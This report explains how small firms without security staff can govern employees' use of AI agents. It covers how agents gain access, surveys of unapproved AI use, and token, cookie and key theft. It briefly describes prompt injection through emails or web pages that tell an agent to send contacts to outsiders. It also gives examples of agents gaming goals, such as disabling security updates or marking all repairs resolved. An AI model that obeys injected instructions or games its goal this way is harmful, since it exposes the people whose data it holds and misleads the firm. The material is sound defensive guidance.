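# How small organisations without security teams can govern staff use of AI agents

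## What is different when staff use AI that acts for them?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can read a mailbox, send a message, change a file, fill in a web form or buy something, using accounts that a person has connected to it. Big companies employ people who decide which programs may access company systems. A small organisation, here meaning one with roughly 2 to 50 people and no security specialist, has an owner or director, somebody who runs the office, and often an IT provider (an outside firm that looks after its computers and accounts, also called a managed service provider).

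Staff sometimes use AI tools without waiting for the organisation's approval. This is called unapproved use, or "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", the older habit of adopting software without asking. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that people who do this rarely mean any harm; they want to get their work done. Their paper is about finding agents on company Windows laptops, using software that a ten-person firm is unlikely to install, but its account of what an agent is applies to organisations of any size.

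### Answering and acting

Canale and Soulis write that "a chatbot answers; an agent acts." The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized firms, illustrates the difference with a business trip. A search tool lists ten hotels near the meeting. A tool that generates text suggests an itinerary and recommends a hotel. An agent compares the options, books the flight and hotel within budget, and adds both to the calendar.

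A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. If it gets a tenant's notice period wrong, the employee may notice while copying the text into an email, whereas an agent may already have sent the email. An agent can also read whatever its accounts can open, while a chatbot sees only what the employee gives it. This difference is easier to miss, but it probably matters more for a firm that holds other people's documents.

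*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the same distinction. Generative AI makes content for a human to use or act on, while an agent also takes the action. The guidance lists the parts of an agent as a language model, external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Canale and Soulis use a shorter test, which an office manager could apply. Software is an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that change something outside the conversation. A commercial product can meet that test, and so can a script of a few dozen lines written by an amateur.

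### A letting agency with ten staff

A hypothetical ten-person letting agency finds tenants for landlords and manages the homes afterwards. The owner releases payments, the office manager set up the email accounts some years ago, and an IT provider helps when something breaks. One of the property managers spends most mornings on repair requests and wants an AI agent to take them over. The agent would read incoming email, look up the tenancy, book a contractor and prepare the payment.

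The firm holds copies of tenants' identity documents, bank details for tenants, landlords and contractors, and twelve years of email. The email includes references, arguments about deposits, a tenant's explanation of why an illness made the rent late, alarm codes, and very likely a few passwords that colleagues sent each other. None of this relates to a dripping tap, but much of it is in the same mailbox as the message about the tap.

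### One repair request, step by step

The property manager types a goal in one sentence, "Deal with the new repair requests." The agent's software passes the sentence to the language model with a list of tools, such as searching mail, sending a message, looking up a tenancy and drafting a payment. The model produces a plan: find the requests, identify the property, check who pays, find a contractor and tell the tenant.

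A language model only produces text, so an AI agent relies on ordinary software to carry out the model's requests. Each request, known as a tool call, is a short piece of text in a fixed format. Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to handle repairs. The first tool call amounts to "search the unread mail for repairs". The software runs the search and adds the result to what the model reads next, in this case one message from a tenant in Flat 3 who has no hot water. The next tool call looks up Flat 3 in the tenancy records, which contain the landlord's name and a note that the agency may spend up to £250 without asking. Another tool call emails a heating engineer, who replies that Thursday morning is free. The AI agent writes to the tenant with the time and, once the invoice arrives, fills in a payment for the owner to release. Each result leads to another step until the model outputs that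 the job is finished.

The property manager wrote one sentence, and the agent responded by making at least five tool calls, two of which each sent an email to someone outside the firm. Some agents start without a written request when a set event occurs, such as a new message arriving.

If the engineer never replies, the agent changes its plan. The Cyber Readiness Institute gives the example of a client who has not signed a contract, where an agent might send a reminder instead of stopping. Older office automation follows fixed rules and would stall there. Because an agent can adapt, nobody can write down beforehand exactly what it will do. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, an agent told to clear the repairs inbox by noon could mark everything as resolved.

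### How an agent gets into the firm's accounts

To do any of this the agent needs access, and there are four common ways for it to get some.

The simplest way to give an agent access is with a password. The property manager types the mail password into the agent's settings or the chat, and the agent logs in. The mail service registers this as the property manager's login, so the agent can do whatever the manager can do in the account. The sure way to shut the agent out is to change the password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a phone prompt or a passkey, may block the login unless the employee approves the prompt for the agent.

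Many agents instead operate a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. If the employee has already signed in to a site in that browser, the agent doesn't need the password. Websites typically recognise a returning user by a small file saved in the browser at login, and treat every click from that browser as the user's. The agent can therefore reach any site where the employee is still signed in. At the letting agency, that would include webmail, the tenancy software and sometimes the bank.

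A connector is a link built to let an agent read from or act in another service. When an employee presses "connect" to link their email, for example, the mail service shows its own page listing the access the agent would get. If the employee agrees, the service issues an access token, a digital key that lets the agent act without the password. The firm can cancel the token later without changing the password. The consent page is often the only time anyone sees the terms in writing, and the employee can accept them with a single click.

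Last, the agent can be a program on the laptop. Canale and Soulis describe such agents as running with the privileges of whoever is using the machine. The agents can open the files and shared folders that the employee can open, run commands and install more software. A home-made script has no installer, so it will not appear in a list of installed products. Agents that run entirely on their maker's servers leave no trace on the laptop for an IT provider to find.

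One agent can use several of these at once, say a connector for the mail and the browser for a plumber's booking page.

### How far the access reaches

An access token's scope is the list of things it allows. A service can let a token read mail without letting it send mail. An agent that uses an employee's password or signed-in browser is not limited by a scope, so it can do whatever the employee's account allows, which in a firm of ten is often nearly everything.

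Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners give two examples of too much access: a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. For the repairs job, least privilege would mean access to the repair messages, read access to the tenancy records, and the ability to prepare a payment but not release it. However, permission to "read mail" often covers a whole mailbox. If the repair messages arrive in the property manager's own inbox, the agent can also read the other twelve years of mail there.

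Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The loop makes this possible because the property manager's sentence and the tenant's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from correspondence. The Cyber Readiness Institute gives the example of a web page with a hidden command to email the firm's contact list to an outside address. For a letting agency, the obvious route is the inbox, since anyone can write to it. The harm depends largely on what else the agent can access.

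A business account is a paid subscription that the organisation, rather than an employee, owns and administers. If the property manager leaves, the agency still controls a business account, but it can no longer see what happens in a personal one. An agent account is a separate login created for the agent, so that its access and actions can be told apart from a person's. The Cyber Readiness Institute tells firms to ask any vendor whether the agent has its own login or uses the employee's, because an employee's login may give the agent access to private staff files or the bank account. If the agent also writes from the property manager's address, the sent folder shows the same name for both, which makes it hard to settle a dispute about who promised what to a landlord.

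Human approval is a setting or rule that requires a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. An agent register is a short list of the agents in use, with each one's owner, purpose and access.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and a small firm that followed the advice literally could not use an agent for much of the work it wants one to do. Even the repairs job, which sounds routine, is at best borderline by that standard because of the mailbox it runs in.

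### Who answers for security

In a small organisation, these choices usually fall to someone who isn't a specialist. The best figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Researchers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. They asked for the person most responsible for cyber security and noted their job title.

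In micro businesses, which have one to nine employees, 3% of the people who answered the questions had a specific IT role. Far more were chief executives (22%), other senior managers (18%) or owners (16%). The letting agency, with ten staff, falls just inside the next band, small businesses with 10 to 49 employees. IT roles were rare there too, and the most common title was general or office manager, at 26%. In charities, 35% were trustees. These figures don't measure exactly how many firms have an IT specialist, but they are a good enough guide to who would be asked "may I connect this to my email?"

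Outside help is more common than in-house expertise. DSIT found that 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier, as did 64% of small businesses and 25% of charities. More than half of micro businesses therefore have no provider, and nearly all of those have no IT person either. The figures do not show whether providers' contracts cover AI tools, and a provider will not have set up an agent that an employee runs on a personal subscription.

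Interviews conducted alongside the survey suggest that some small firms rely on IT providers or family for advice. The chief executive of one small business said the IT provider "has the final say in control". The owner of a micro business had asked family, since "all the grandkids are sort of into it", but found their answers too detailed. Only 17% of small businesses had heard of the guide that the government's National Cyber Security Centre publishes for them. In the previous year, 33% of small businesses and 14% of micro businesses had given staff cyber security training or awareness sessions.

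### Agents on an ordinary subscription

All those answers date from 2025, and agents for people with no technical background have spread quickly since. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced one on 8 September, a personal agent "built for everyone". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by late October. Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) put the number above 11 million on 9 November. Muse reached the UK on 24 November, on phones, the web and WhatsApp, according to Levytam's *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (2026).

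Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said that about a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it daily, and that linking it to email or a calendar is among the popular uses, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Dots. It can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. When it launched in September, it required a subscription of $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month and brought it to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Because Dots is a feature inside ChatGPT, an owner who hears that staff "just use ChatGPT" can no longer tell whether they are asking it questions or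 giving it access to a mailbox.

These are consumer products, and OpenAI tests its agents on errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries. None of the user counts separates work use from private use, and the products themselves only loosely separate the two. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots also connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams, where many offices hold their internal conversations. The property manager at the letting agency could put $20 a month on a personal card without telling anyone, and may be able to connect the work mailbox by approving a single consent page.

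## How much AI do staff in small firms use without approval?

Nobody has a reliable figure for unapproved AI use in firms with fewer than 50 people. Published estimates range from 19% to 64%, but the lower figure is the share of AI-using German firms whose leaders had recently come across unapproved use, and the higher is the share of employees, at mostly larger firms, who admitted to it. Companies with a commercial interest paid for both estimates. Better surveys ask whether people use AI at all, or who introduced it, rather than whether it was approved. They suggest that around half the staff of small American firms use AI for work, mainly for writing and summarising, and that staff often introduced it themselves. In the best of these surveys, conducted in May 2026, very few had handed whole tasks over to AI.

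### What workers report

The best figures on staff come from the Main Street AI Monitor, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) published in June. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,070 people who work at American organisations with 2 to 499 employees. It used a probability sample, which selects people at random. Many commercial surveys instead use volunteers from online panels, who may well be keener on new software than their colleagues are.

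Half of the workers in the Ipsos survey used AI at work, which is about the national level. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in firms of every size in February, and half used AI in their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In the Ipsos survey, the share was 43% in firms of two to nine people and 59% in firms of 100 to 249. The foundation announced these figures as shares of businesses, although Ipsos interviewed workers. The 43% is more relevant to a ten-person firm than the overall half, since a firm of 400 probably has an IT department.

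Among workers who used AI, 64% said they mainly used it for personal productivity, such as drafting, summarising and brainstorming, and 26% used it to help with recurring tasks. Only 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

Ipsos also asked workers how AI had arrived in their organisation. Nineteen per cent said mostly through employees exploring tools on their own, 11% said mostly through guidance or direction from the organisation, and the other 70% gave some other answer. No other sound survey comes as close to measuring unapproved use in small firms, but this question doesn't measure whether the use was approved. The owner of a letting agency might tell everyone to try a few tools and report back, so staff would be leading with the owner's approval. Or the owner might pay for one chatbot while a property manager quietly uses another.

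About one in ten workers said they had been offered formal AI training. The foundation runs a programme to bring basic AI training to 10,000 small businesses, so it has an interest in a low figure. But the sampling is sound, and that interest probably didn't affect the result much. Nearly half of the workers (47%) gave privacy or security concerns as a barrier to using AI, which suggests that many staff do think about the risk.

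### What organisations report

For organisations, the most reliable count comes from the UK breaches survey, in which DSIT first asked about AI in autumn 2025. Ipsos also ran this survey, selecting businesses and charities at random and interviewing most of them by phone. DSIT weighted the answers to match the UK's businesses and charities. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

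Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 19% had no plans to adopt AI but might at some point, and 45% said it was not relevant to their organisation. Adoption was higher among medium (39%) and large businesses (45%). Most British firms have fewer than ten employees, so the overall 21% mainly reflects very small firms.

Charities were slightly behind. Among registered charities, 18% had adopted AI tools and 57% thought AI was not relevant. DSIT groups charities by income, not staff numbers, so the results have no separate figure for ten-person charities. A charity with ten salaries to pay probably has an income of several hundred thousand pounds, close to the £500,000 at which the top band starts. In that band, 32% had adopted AI.

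DSIT also asked organisations that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks. Among businesses, 24% had them, 38% planned to within a year and 31% had no such plans. Among charities, the figures were 27%, 37% and 28%. The 24% is a slightly unfair measure of neglect because it includes firms that were only considering AI and had less reason to prepare. But even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI, only about a third of adopters would have them.

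Some of the people DSIT interviewed were in no hurry to adopt AI. One, at a small administration firm, wanted AI to have something like an accountant's qualification "before I'd even let it go anywhere near our spreadsheets". Another said their small firm's only AI was a chatbot on its website. Both were describing what their firm had decided, and they may not have known whether colleagues were using AI on their phones.

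### Counting firms and counting people

DSIT's figure of 21% of businesses is much lower than the 43% of workers in the smallest American firms, and the real gap is wider than the 22 percentage points between them.

If 43% of the staff in a hundred five-person firms used AI, there would be 215 users. If they were concentrated in as few firms as possible, 43 firms would have users. If colleagues took up AI independently of one another, about 94 firms would have at least one. The real number is somewhere in between, because people in the same office copy each other and do similar work. DSIT's 21% is below that range.

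Some of the difference must come from place and date. The DSIT survey covered Britain and the Ipsos Monitor covered America, and DSIT finished its fieldwork about five months before Ipsos began. Small firms have also been moving from occasional to steady use, according to JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*. The questions differ too, because a firm "adopts" a tool when someone in charge decides to, whereas a worker can use one without any such decision. Unapproved use would produce this kind of gap, but subtracting one survey's figure from the other's can't show how common it is, because too much else differs between them.

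A comparison within the United States points the same way. Between 19 May and 4 June, Ipsos surveyed 750 American small business owners and operators for the same foundation. Fwu and Cosar (2026) report that 29% of them said owners or leaders were mostly driving AI adoption, 19% said employees were, and 26% said both were equally. Only 11% of workers credited the organisation. Fwu and Cosar suggest that owners may see themselves as setting the direction while staff experience something more informal. The owners and workers were not from the same firms, so they were not describing the same events. Even so, owners seem to be an unreliable source on how staff use AI, and most surveys of small firms question owners and managers.

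### Surveys that ask about approval

WatchGuard's *Employees Drive Rising Cybersecurity Risk As Shadow AI and Unsafe Work Habits* (2026) has the figure that gets the most attention. The security company surveyed 684 employees online in eight countries in April, and 64% admitted to using unauthorised AI tools for work. Employees know what they use, so they were the right people to ask. But every organisation in the survey had between 50 and 500 staff, so even the smallest were at the top of the size range for firms without a security specialist. TechInformed's *WatchGuard survey finds password reuse and shadow AI among SMB employees* adds that WatchGuard did not publish its sampling details, its results by country or its full questionnaire. Without the questionnaire, we cannot tell what the employees took "unauthorised" to mean.

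The October study of firms that build their own AI asked leaders instead. Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to small businesses through IT providers, surveyed 1,150 owners, executives and managers at firms with 5 to 499 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. According to IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster Than They Can* (2026), 35% of the firms that use AI had discovered tools, workflows or agents running without official approval in the previous six months.

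*Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* (Constantin, 2026) counts a firm only if somebody used AI without approval and somebody in charge noticed. The rates were 55% in Sweden, 42% in the United States, 24% in the United Kingdom and 19% in Germany. Sweden also had the highest share of firms with a formal, documented review of the AI they build (45%), and the United Kingdom had the lowest (23%), so Swedish firms may find more because they look more. There may also be more to find in Sweden and the United States, where more than three-quarters of AI-using firms run something they built themselves, compared with little more than half in the other two countries. Four countries are too few to decide between these explanations. Either way, the 24% is not much reassurance for a British owner.

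In a 2025 survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, 43% admitted to sharing sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, including internal documents, financial data and client data. This is probably a better guide to the risk than either of the headline figures on approval, because the survey avoided the word "approved" and asked about something people can remember doing. The survey was not limited to small firms, so the figure could be higher or lower in a firm of ten.

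It is hard to say whether AI use is approved when a firm has no rule about it. Suppose the owner of the letting agency has never mentioned AI, and a property manager uses a free chatbot to soften a letter about rent arrears. On a strict definition the use is unapproved, because the organisation has not agreed to it. The property manager may well tell a survey that it was allowed, since nobody had forbidden it, while a more anxious colleague would say the opposite about the same use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines shadow IT as business technology outside an organisation's asset-management and risk processes, as TechInformed notes. In a firm with no such processes, this definition would cover nearly all business technology.

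It is also less clear what counts as approved when a product changes after approval. An owner who agreed to ChatGPT in the spring may not have meant to agree to Dots, the agent OpenAI has since added to it. To learn what happens in their own office, owners will find it easier to leave approval aside and ask staff which AI tools they used for work this month, whose accounts they used, and what they connected to the tools, which takes an afternoon in a firm of ten.

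### How many firms have a rule, or train anyone

Estimates of how many small firms have an AI policy vary as much as estimates of use. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), produced with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covered 1,000 business leaders. 87.3% of the firms used AI, and 45.6% had formal guidelines for it, according to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026).

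The National Cybersecurity Alliance's advice page, *AI Best Practices for Small Businesses*, turns this into the stronger claim that nearly 88% of small business owners use AI tools and 54% use them without formal guidelines. But the 54% appears to be everyone outside the 45.6% with guidelines, which would include firms that don't use AI. If none of those non-users had guidelines, about 48% of AI-using firms would lack them. The respondents also weren't all owners, but ranged from executives of very small companies to managers at firms with up to 1,000 staff.

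The security company ESET surveyed 4,400 decision-makers in 13 countries for its *SMB Cyber Readiness Index 2026* (2026). The results were much more encouraging, with 69% of organisations already having policies to limit unapproved AI. However, the survey only covered organisations with at least 25 endpoints (devices such as laptops and phones), which would exclude a ten-person firm where everyone has one laptop and one phone. Managers might also count different things as a policy, such as a blocked website or a sentence in the staff handbook.

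DSIT's 24% is the lowest and oldest of the three figures, but it comes from the best sample. It covers security practices, which are narrower than guidelines. A randomly chosen firm of ten people probably has no written rule on AI, but the evidence for this is an average across three questions that are hard to compare.

The Ipsos survey's finding that one in ten workers had formal training is the most reliable figure for small firms. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's 2025 survey implies a higher share, since 58% of AI users had received no training on the security or privacy risks. But that survey included big employers, and people may also have counted a short video or a talk at a staff meeting, which they would not call "formal" training. In the Alliance's 2026 survey, more than 40% of leaders said they most needed training sessions of 15 to 30 minutes.

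Articles about small firms and AI also often cite a survey of 2,210 small and medium-sized businesses worldwide, which the software company Sage paid the research firm IDC to run. *Cyber Threats Driving SMB Worries (and Spending)* (Parker, 2026) reports that 52% ranked cyber security and data protection among their top priorities for the next year, and that 33% prioritised scaling up AI. These figures describe plans, so they don't show how much AI staff used or who had approved it.

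The table lists the main surveys, with the strongest designs at the top.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Size of organisation | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street AI Monitor, U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation | 8–11 May 2026 | 1,070 US workers, probability sample | 2–499 employees | Workers who use AI at work (50%); adoption "driven mostly by employees exploring tools on their own" (19%) |
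| UK breaches survey, DSIT | August–December 2025 | 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, random sample | Businesses of any size except sole traders; charities by income | Organisations that "adopted some AI tools" (21% and 18%) |
| Owner survey, Fwu and Cosar | 19 May–4 June 2026 | 750 US owners and operators, online panels | Up to 500 employees, no sole proprietors | Adoption "mostly employee-driven" (19%) |
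| Pax8, in IT Business Net | Third quarter of 2026 | 1,150 leaders in four countries, online | 5–499 employees | AI-using firms that discovered AI "without official approval" in six months (35%) |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance and CISA | Published 2026 | 1,000 business leaders | 2–1,000 employees | Firms that use AI (87.3%); firms with "formal guidelines" (45.6%) |
| WatchGuard | April 2026 | 684 employees in eight countries, online | 50–500 employees | Employees using "unauthorized AI tools for work" (64%) |
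| ESET | Published 2026 | 4,400 decision-makers in 13 countries | 25–1,000 endpoints | Organisations with policies to limit "unapproved or shadow AI usage" (69%) |
| Sage and IDC, in Parker | Published May 2026 | 2,210 businesses worldwide | "Small to medium" | Firms that prioritise scaling AI (33%) |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Estimates differ partly because of how researchers find respondents. For the survey of 750 owners, Ipsos recruited from online panels of business people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Survey Methodology* states that the sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense", meaning that Ipsos had no list of all small businesses to draw from. Ipsos then adjusted the answers to match the real mix of regions, industries and firm sizes. That helps, but it cannot correct for missing owners who neither join online panels nor use AI. Pax8 rightly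 calls its margin of error, about 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample, "nominal", because such a margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled.

The verb in the question matters at least as much. Channel Dive reported that in an earlier Pax8 survey of 400 American leaders, nine in ten firms were "actively using or experimenting with AI". An owner who had tried a chatbot twice would belong in that group. The same owner might well pick "may adopt AI, but no plans to do so" from DSIT's list of answers, and both answers would be accurate.

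Surveys also differ in what they count as "small". A limit of 500 or 1,000 staff includes companies with IT departments, written policies and possibly a security manager. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's survey, 20% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used no AI, against 2.3% of the largest firms. By their leaders' account, then, about four in five firms under 50 did use it. That is still almost four times DSIT's figure, so size alone does not explain much of the difference.

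Researchers disagree on whether AI use varies with firm size. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that use in small businesses was "virtually identical to that in large ones", with only about one person in five using AI professionally. The other surveys all show a gap. In surveys of firms, part of this gap arises because a larger company is more likely to include at least one user, even if each employee is no more likely to use AI. The Ipsos survey compared workers instead, so its 16-point difference is better evidence that people in very small firms use AI less.

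Finally, some sponsors profit when their findings cause alarm. WatchGuard, which designs its products for IT providers, described its findings as an opportunity for them. SecureWorld's *SMBs and AI* advises security professionals to "treat the governance gap as a service opportunity". These interests affect which questions get asked and which answer goes in the headline, though they don't mean that anyone made the numbers up. A company in this business also has little reason to publicise a survey in which small firms were doing fine.

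### How much of this is about agents?

Almost all of these figures are about AI in general, which in practice still mostly means chatbots. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), answered by 1,533 members of the American labour force in June, asked those in work how much they use "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or applications". Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym could give the same answer as someone whose agent replies to the office email. DSIT's phrase, "AI tools", is just as broad.

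Two results give some indication of agent use. The first is that 6% of AI users in the Main Street AI Monitor had automated workflows with minimal human involvement. Since half of the workers used AI, that is about 3% of everyone in the survey, or roughly 30 people. This is an imperfect measure of agent use because it would include an automation that follows fixed rules and uses AI for one step, and it would miss an agent whose user checks every action.

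The other result, from Pax8, is much higher. Two-thirds of the AI-using firms had built at least one AI solution that was in regular use, and another 19% were making prototypes. Among the builders, 46% were building or testing agents that complete multi-step tasks on their own, and 52% were developing automated workflows that connect AI to other business systems. Between 31% and 40% of AI-using firms were therefore working on an agent, depending on whether firms with only a prototype count as builders.

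Pax8 used a broad measure, which helps reconcile these two results. It counted a whole firm of 400 if one team was testing something, and "building or testing" includes projects that never handle a real customer. Its respondents were also people involved in technology decisions, who may define "agent" broadly. The Ipsos figure is more believable for ordinary staff, but it is from May, before Muse and Dots came out. As Constantin mentions, Meta has since added a version of Muse for small businesses that links the agent to Shopify, a service for running online shops.

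Neither Ipsos nor Pax8 announced a separate figure for agents in firms with fewer than 50 staff. Pax8's 35% figure for unapproved AI combines tools, workflows and agents, so it doesn't show how many of the discoveries involved software that could take actions. DSIT's survey is sound on charities' use of AI overall, but its adoption questions did not separate agents from other AI.

As a rough estimate, if 3% of workers had automated something with little supervision by May, and were spread evenly across firms, about a quarter of ten-person firms had at least one such worker. The real share was probably lower then, because these workers tend to work together and the smallest firms use less AI. But agents have spread since May, so a quarter is probably an underestimate now.

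## What goes wrong when an agent uses a staff member's own accounts and passwords?

An employee who sets up an agent without asking anyone can only connect it to their own accounts and any that colleagues share. The mail service or the tenancy software then treats whatever the agent does as the employee's work. This may do no harm day to day, but it becomes a problem when somebody steals the access or the employee leaves. Changing the password, the obvious response in both cases, isn't enough for several of the ways agents connect.

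### A password typed into an agent

If the property manager at the letting agency types the password for the shared repairs mailbox into an agent's chat window, the password stays in the conversation history, on the servers of the company that runs the agent, and possibly in the agent's memory (the notes that some agents keep between tasks). Anyone who later gets into the property manager's AI account can read it. The Cyber Readiness Institute suggests asking vendors how to permanently delete a single memory, such as a password someone gave an agent by accident.

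The damage is greater if the same password opens other accounts. In WatchGuard's survey, 76% of employees admitted to reusing passwords and 30% to sharing them, according to SC Media's *WatchGuard report highlights employee behavior risks for SMBs* (2026). The survey covered no organisation with fewer than 50 staff, so these figures are only a rough guide to a ten-person office. Sharing could easily be more common there, since one software login often costs less than five separate ones.

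Sharing a login also makes it harder to tell from the activity log who did what. If five people and an agent all log in as "repairs", the log records all six under that name. An office manager who finds a folder of invoices missing can see when it was deleted and perhaps the internet address the deletion came from. But the address may not identify who deleted it, because an agent running on its maker's servers and a colleague working from a café would both have unfamiliar addresses.

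Changing a shared mailbox's password shuts out an agent that has to log in again and a former employee who remembers the old password. It also locks out everyone else who uses the mailbox until someone shares the new password, so staff have a reason to put off the change. Any other accounts that use the old password can still be accessed with it.

### An agent in a signed-in browser

After a staff member passes multi-factor authentication, a file called a session cookie keeps their browser signed in. A thief who copies that file to another computer is signed in too, without having to pass multi-factor authentication.

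*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports an attack on users of Anthropic's Claude in August 2026. Criminals had spread infostealers, programs that quietly copy saved passwords and cookies from a computer. They picked out the Claude login sessions from the stolen data and used up the victims' paid allowance. Anthropic signed the victims out everywhere, which cancelled the stolen sessions, then removed their saved payment cards and refunded the unauthorised charges. It told them to remove the malware before changing any passwords, because the malware could copy the new ones too. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

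Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reports that two-factor authentication made no difference for that victim. Anthropic described the warning sign as a usage allowance that ran down while the user wasn't working, which an employee could easily mistake for a technical fault.

Anthropic described stolen usage, not stolen mail, but eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* points out that a session may also carry connections to other tools. Someone with a stolen session for an agent linked to a mailbox could ask the agent to search the mailbox.

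Nobody has counted how often this happens to small firms, but stolen sessions are easy to find. Okta, which sells identity security, examined data from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals had given away on Telegram in August. It found Anthropic login cookies on 404 of the computers (about 7%) and Google login cookies on 4,144 (about 71%). Okta concluded that most of the computers held AI-related sessions, but that is true only because a Google login covers Google's AI as well as its other services. If a firm keeps its mail with Google, a stolen login could expose that too. About 94% of the Google cookies had not expired, although a cookie can stop working early if the user signs out.

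Attackers can also get in through the browser agent itself. The security company LayerX found that a malicious browser extension could take control of Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and use it to reach the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking*. Anthropic released a fix.

The activity record is probably least useful when an agent works in an employee's signed-in browser, because the site records the agent's clicks as coming from the employee's usual browser and laptop. A thief using a copied cookie should be noticeable by location, but Okta describes software that criminals use to disguise their location. A former employee whose home browser is still signed in doesn't need such software.

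### Tokens and keys that outlive the password

A connector gives an agent access to an account without sharing the password, but that access can continue after the password changes. Although the access token is often short-lived, the agent also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the employee.

Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most kinds of program, and each use produces a new one, so an agent that runs every morning could keep its access for years. Microsoft also doesn't cancel the old refresh token when a program uses it, so a stolen copy can keep working alongside the real one.

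Whether a new password ends a program's access depends on how the program connected and who changed the password. The table gives Microsoft's rules for four common events. The last column covers "confidential clients", Microsoft's term for what are typically services that run on their maker's servers, as many agents do.

| Event | Browser login made with a password | Browser login made without one, such as with a passkey | Connected service on its maker's servers |
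|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The employee changes the password | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| An administrator resets it in the Microsoft 365 admin center | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | Ends | Ends | Ends |

An office manager is unlikely to guess these rules. If an administrator resets the password through the Azure portal, another of Microsoft's management sites, the connected service keeps its access. Microsoft also warns that even after a full revocation, there can be a delay before access stops.

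By contrast, when a user changes their password, Google cancels the tokens that let other programs read that user's mail, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. (OAuth is the standard behind most "connect" buttons.) Programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for small automations, keep their access even if they read mail. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) says the company limited the first version to mail to spare users disruption, and left out programs installed from its Marketplace. The current rule still covers only "certain products", so an agent connected to the calendar or shared files may keep its access after a password change.

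Home-made agents often instead use an API key, a long string of characters that identifies a program to a service. People paste these keys into settings files or send them to a colleague in the office chat, where everyone in the conversation can find them later. Changing a password generally doesn't disable a key, which may work until someone deletes it at the service that issued it.

Okta found 24 working keys to AI services in the same stolen data, and it reports that newer infostealers search for the files where AI tools store such keys. Thieves mostly want to run AI at someone else's expense, and one software architect was billed $25,000. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers were still harvesting AI access tokens in November. A stolen key to the letting agency's tenancy software would probably lead to a smaller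 bill but expose the tenants' records.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that keys are easier to steal when an organisation never changes them or uses the same one for several agents. They add that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity leaves logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. If the letting agency uses one key for the repairs agent and a script that writes to landlords, it can't cancel the key for one without stopping the other.

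### How thieves used Drift's tokens

Attackers can also steal tokens from the supplier that holds them, without touching a customer's computers. The best-documented case involving an AI product is the 2025 theft from Salesloft, an American sales software company.

Salesloft ran Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales. Businesses connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and some also connected it to their Google mail. Drift held the tokens for these connections.

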